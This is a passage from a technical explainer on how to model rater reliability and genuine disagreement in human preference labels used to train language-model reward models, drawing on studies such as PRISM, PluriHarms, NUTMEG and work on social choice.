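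One substitute is to estimate the reliability of each comparison, as RW-DPO does, but a single label gives little evidence of whether it is wrong. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, RW-DPO flagged only about 30% of the reversed labels, and it also flagged 11% to 13% of the correct ones.

Huang and colleagues tried another substitute on HelpSteer2, which has no rater identifiers. They treated each judgment's position in the list as a rater, so all the first judgments came from "rater 0", all the second ones from "rater 1", and so on. The six positions had reliability scores from 0.48 to 0.70, which suggests that they differ systematically. (These scores average over three categories, so a rater who ignores the responses would score one third, not one half.) But each position may mix many people, and this method could not find a spammer whose labels are spread over all six.

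Without rater identifiers, we also can't run several of the checks on a fitted model. We can't resample whole raters, see whether one person supplied a tenth of the data, or compare someone's labels with their gold answers. We also can't look for groups of raters who consistently want different things. A random code for each rater is enough to do all of this without publishing anyone's name.

The benefit of rater identifiers to the final policy is less clear. Cao and colleagues used the identifiers in MultiPref to fit a separate reliability for each of the 227 raters. This raised Llama's adjusted win rate to 41.1%, from 36.7% with plain DPO, which ignores reliability. A fairer test would remove the identifiers from the same data, fit one shared reliability, and measure how much of the gain remained.

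## When raters disagree because they want different things

Farah disagreed with the majority because she noticed errors that the other raters missed. Raters can also disagree when nobody has missed anything, because they want different things from a response. The methods so far assume that one true set of scores applies to everyone, so they can explain a vote against the ranking only as a close call between the two items or an error by the rater.

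The model treats a rater who consistently sides with the minority as unreliable, because it has no other way to explain the pattern. Chen, Jiao and Lin interpret p as the share of the crowd that prefers one item, which counts a thoughtful dissenter as fully reliable. But the model makes a fresh draw for every label, so if p = 0.7, a fully reliable rater should pick the less popular item about 30% of the time. The chance that such a rater picks it 20 times in a row is about 3 in 100 billion.

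### Seven raters against three

Suppose ten raters each compare a response in style A with an equally accurate response in style B on 20 prompts. Seven raters pick A every time and three pick B every time. If we treat the styles as two items, the models from earlier sections give very different results.

| Model | Estimate for the three raters | Effective vote | Win probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
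| Plain Bradley-Terry | None | 7 to 3 | 0.70 |
| Coin model | q near 0 | 7 to 0 | Near 1 |
| Flip model | ρ near 0 | Close to 10 to 0 | Near 1 |

Plain Bradley-Terry reproduces the split. The coin model can fit the seven raters better by setting A's win probability near 1, because their labels never vary. It then treats the other three raters' labels as guesses. With a flat prior on q, the mean q of each of the three falls to about 0.05, so their labels have almost no effect.

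The flip model can explain all 200 labels by treating the three raters as reversed. Each rater's Beta(4,1) prior is updated to near Beta(4,21), with a mean of 0.16. Another label for B from one of them then counts as evidence for A, at odds of up to 21 to 4. Chen and colleagues designed Crowd-BT to do this because they considered such a rater malicious or poorly informed. Bugakova and colleagues point out that people who prefer a less popular document may be neither spammers nor malicious.

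Checking held-out labels wouldn't reveal the problem. The flip model correctly predicts that the three raters will keep choosing B, so it scores far better than plain Bradley-Terry.

The damage can also affect questions on which everyone agrees. Suppose half of each rater's comparisons are about style and half are about factual accuracy, and all ten raters judge accuracy well. The three raters agree with the majority on half their labels, so their estimated reliability is about 0.5. The model then discards their accurate factual judgments along with their views on style.

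If each person gives only one label, the model can't identify who is in the minority. It still exaggerates the majority's lead if it assumes some error. With ρ = 0.8 for everyone, a 70% share of the labels for A implies a win probability of 0.83, because the model treats some of the labels for B as reversals.

Even plain Bradley-Terry doesn't guarantee that the trained language model will use both styles. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the final step of training multiplies the probability of each response by an exponential of its reward. A 7-to-3 split gives a reward gap of 0.85. If the original model used both styles equally often and training applies the reward unscaled, the new model uses A 70% of the time. If training multiplies the reward by five, the new model uses A almost 99% of the time.

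### When one scale makes sense

Supporters of a single scale would say that many tasks do have a right answer. The reading-difficulty project was meant to recover each passage's grade level, and FaceAge was meant to recover people's ages. A rater who thinks a 60-year-old looks younger than a 30-year-old has made a mistake. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls this kind of disagreement noise, and traces it to lapses of attention, unclear guidelines and mistakes by raters or administrators. On this view, the organisers should find the cause and fix it.

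A written guideline can extend this argument to less factual tasks. If a company asks which response follows its policy on medical advice, a rater who dislikes the policy should still apply it, so personal taste counts as error. This works only if the guideline settles the comparison. "Pick the more helpful response" doesn't, because raters must still decide whether detail matters more than brevity.

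Opponents reply that questions of taste or values may have no shared answer to recover. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* treats disagreement as signal when raters must draw on their own beliefs and experiences. Halpern and colleagues argue that fitting one reward in these cases is a collective decision as well as an estimate, because it combines conflicting preferences. The training loss determines whose preferences prevail, even though no one chose that rule.

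Many projects contain both kinds of question. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* filters out logically inconsistent labels as errors but keeps differences in how good raters think a response is. For example, one rater might call a pair "good" and "normal" while another calls it "good" and "bad". Keeping these differences helps when raters agree on which response is better, but the seven raters and the three disagree about that.

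### Labels without a stable preference

Both sides assume that raters have preferences for the labels to record. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this is often false. Drawing on research into opinion surveys, they divide responses into four types:

- **Non-attitudes:** the person has no real preference but answers because the task requires it.
- **Constructed preferences:** the person forms a view on the spot, and a different wording or context could have produced another view.
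- **Measurement artifacts:** the answer comes from a fault in the task or a misunderstanding of it.
- **Genuine preferences:** the person has a real view, though it may be weak.

Some people in two datasets rated the same or similar material more than once. In PRISM, a collection of ratings of chatbot responses, the same person's scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale for 136 of 683 pairs of similar material. One person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful prompts are, 16.7% of the ratings on equivalent pairs differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

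Ghafouri and colleagues then classified 44 inconsistencies on identical PRISM material as 25 non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, 4 artifacts and 1 genuine but unsettled preference. The sample included only cases where the rater had been inconsistent, so the 57% share of non-attitudes doesn't apply to preference labels in general. The data were also ratings on a 100-point scale, and people may be more consistent when comparing two responses.

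In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the other half. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency isn't just random noise. Part of the gap could come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting inconsistent raters would improve a reward model.

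If raters have no preference between two greetings and choose at random, Bradley-Terry gives the greetings similar scores, which is reasonable. Constructed preferences are more dangerous when they all lean the same way. For example, if the wording of the instructions makes most people favour formal responses, the model will score formality as if it were quality.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a richer error model could fit many of these patterns, but they object that the causes need different treatment. We should exclude or downweight non-attitudes, redesign questions that produce unstable answers, fix faulty tasks, and preserve disagreement between people with genuine preferences. We can't determine which of these to do from a single reliability per rater.

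### What a single reward can represent

If every rater does have a stable preference, we can use social choice theory, which studies ways of combining individual preferences into a group decision, to understand what a single reward represents. Halpern and colleagues explain that with unlimited labels and a separate score for each response, Bradley-Terry ranks responses by their Borda score, the probability that a random rater prefers the response to a randomly chosen alternative.

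Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The table shows how often each response wins.

| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Bradley-Terry ranks B first, even though most raters prefer A to both alternatives. B is the compromise, because nobody ranks it last. Some would welcome this result, while others would object that it favours bland responses over ones that many people love and many others dislike.

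If we replace the labels on each pair with the majority's choice before training, A comes first because it wins both its comparisons. The flip model also puts A first when it fits a reliability for each rater. It can fit the 60% perfectly and give the others a reliability of about one third, since they agree with the majority's ranking on only one pair in three. So modeling rater reliability can change the winner even if nobody makes an error.

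The Borda score also depends on which alternatives we include. If we add three near-copies of B and raters split evenly between the copies, B's average drops to 58% while A's stays at 60%. A now ranks first, although nobody has changed their mind. This could easily happen with language models, which often generate several versions of the same answer.

Some sets of preferences don't fit any single reward, such as the earlier cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses the same cycle to show why. Each win requires a reward gap of log 2, so the gaps around the cycle would have to add up to 3 log 2, but they always add up to zero. The best single reward gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% for every pair.

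Dong and colleagues split a reward model's avoidable loss into two parts: one from features too coarse to distinguish responses that people judge differently, and one from disagreements that no single reward can fit. Richer features reduce the first but can expose more of the second. In their experiments, the total was often lowest with a moderate number of features. Extra features shouldn't worsen the best possible fit, because a network could ignore them, so the higher loss presumably comes from how the rewards were fitted to limited data.

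A shared network can fail even when every rater agrees. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that, when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, the fitted reward can rank one response higher even though every rater prefers the other. This can happen because the same weights must also fit all the other comparisons, which can outweigh the unanimous one.

Pairwise shares also don't show how strongly people feel. A 50–50 split could mean that nobody cares or that two equal groups have strong and opposite preferences, and one label per person can't distinguish these cases. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough to identify the different types of rater, under certain assumptions about how preferences are structured. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a more pessimistic result, that identifying the types requires rankings of at least three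 responses. Both require knowing which answers came from the same person, which is another reason to keep rater identifiers.

### Telling error from taste

Repeating some questions can help distinguish random noise from raters wanting different things. Suppose A wins 70% of the labels on a pair. If each label were an independent draw, a rater who saw the pair twice would give the same answer 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). If instead seven of ten raters always want A and three always want B, they would all repeat their answers. With 100 repeated questions, this difference is easy to see. The two showings should be far enough apart that raters don't remember their first answer. Swapping the two sides and slightly rewording the instructions also shows whether position or phrasing affects the choice.

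Consistency doesn't prove that a preference is genuine. Someone who misread "better" as "worse" will give the same wrong answer twice. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that raters can each interpret a word consistently but differently from one another. If one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both will pass a repeat test. Interviewing a few raters about how they understood the instructions can reveal both problems.

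We can fit one ranking to all the labels, then see which raters disagree with it and on which topics. Differences in taste should cluster in certain topics and groups of people, while random errors should be spread across topics. To check whether a pattern is due to chance, we can shuffle the raters' group labels many times and see how often an equally strong pattern appears.

Studying this kind of disagreement requires several identified people to judge the same pairs. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that few preference data sets include such judgments. In PRISM, each conversation has only one participant, so no two people rate the same item. MultiPref is more useful because two crowdworkers and two screened experts judge every pair.

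The flip model can't distinguish raters with opposite tastes from raters who press the wrong button, because both groups disagree with the majority in the same way. Gold questions, which have checkable answers, separate the two groups, since only the raters who press the wrong button will get them wrong.

The gold answers must not come from the crowd's own preferences. Chen and colleagues suggest that, without experts, a pair could serve as gold if more than ten raters have judged it and at least 90% agree. That is sensible for factual questions, but on questions of taste, a 5% minority would fail the test just for being a minority.

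The table shows what each cause would typically look like across the three tests.

| Cause | Same question again | Disagreement with the majority | Gold questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random clicking | Half the answers change | On all topics | Half right |
| Reversed buttons | Same answer | On all topics | Nearly all wrong |
| Different taste | Same answer | On certain topics, often shared by a group | Nearly all right |
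| No stable preference | Answer changes, perhaps with the wording | Mostly on pairs with little to choose between | Nearly all right |

Without such tests, removing the raters who disagree most is risky. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested common spam filters on two data sets with known spammers. In one, 123 people, 19 of them spammers, judged whether chatbot conversations were harmful. In the other, 207 crowdworkers, 40 of them spammers, answered questions about their work. One of the filters, MACE, resembles the coin model but also estimates which answers each person tends to give when not paying attention.

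The filters often removed honest people with unusual opinions and left spammers in. On the crowdworker survey, no filter classified people more accurately than assuming that nobody was a spammer. Most spammers looked like everyone else, and those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer instead of answering at random. Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing fewer than 5% of raters. Beyond that point, every filter they tested moved the average label away from the honest raters' average.

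### Remedies and their costs

**Keeping ρ at 0.5 or above** is the same as using the coin model, so the effective vote is 7 to 0 instead of 10 to 0. The minority's view is still lost, and so is the information from raters who really did reverse their answers.

We can keep the 7-to-3 split by estimating reliability from gold questions alone and holding it fixed while fitting the scores. If all ten raters have ρ = 0.95, the estimated win probability of A is 0.72, close to the true share of 0.70. Every rater must answer enough gold questions, and those questions must resemble the ordinary comparisons. This method still produces only one ranking, but a rater's taste doesn't lower their estimated reliability.

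The model can estimate a separate reliability for each rater on each topic. The three raters' low reliability on style then no longer reduces the weight given to their factual judgments. But each estimate rests on fewer labels, and the model still treats their taste in style as error. This approach works best when the topics separate checkable questions from matters of taste.

**Fit several sets of scores.** We can assume that the crowd contains several groups, each with its own score vector θ. If π_g is the share of raters in group g, the probability of all the labels from one rater is

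Σ_g π_g × (the product of that rater's label probabilities under θ_g).

Each group's scores can have a Dirichlet prior, and so can the group shares. Each rater still has a reliability, but it now measures agreement with their own group. When fitting the model, we need to start the groups with different scores, because expectation-maximisation will keep them identical if they start out that way.

A few labels may be enough to place a rater in a group. Suppose 70% of raters belong to a group that picks A 95% of the time, and 30% to a group that picks B 95% of the time. After one label for B, the rater has an 89% chance of belonging to the second group. After two, the chance is over 99%. Real groups are rarely this distinct, and we also have to choose how many there are. Raters who press the wrong button can look like a group with opposite tastes, so we still need gold questions.

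In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) test a version for labelling single items, in which each known group has its own correct answer. They simulated 150 raters, 80% in one group and 20% in the other. NUTMEG's estimates of rater competence had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, which assumes one correct answer for everyone.

Recovering a small group's views takes many labels per item. In another simulation, NUTMEG recovered the views of a group that made up 30% of raters with 92% accuracy from five labels per item. For a group that made up 10%, it would have needed more than 15. With five randomly chosen raters, 59% of items get no label from the smaller group. Recruiting more people from that group would therefore help more than collecting extra labels from everyone.

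NUTMEG also requires the organisers to know each rater's group, which may mean collecting personal data, and the groups they record may not be the ones that explain the disagreement. On real data, Ivey and colleagues found that grouping raters by age, gender, race or education improved predictions of how polite people would find a text. Grouping made no significant difference to predictions of offensiveness, where people within the same group also disagreed.

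*MiCRo* (2025) applies the mixture idea to reward models. It combines several Bradley-Terry models with weights that depend on the prompt, so it suits raters who agree about arithmetic but disagree about humour.

We can divide raters into groups and train a separate reward model on each group's labels. This is the most flexible option, but each model has less data and has to learn the factual knowledge that all the groups share. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies an alternative in which one model infers a new person's reward function from a few examples of their choices.

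We then have to decide which reward model to use for each user. If users are split 7 to 3 like the raters, always using style A gives 70% of them what they want. Randomly choosing A 70% of the time preserves variety but gives users their preferred style only 58% of the time. Asking users which style they want could satisfy nearly everyone, and is probably the best solution for matters of style. For political or moral questions, Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation can narrow the information people see and reinforce their existing views.
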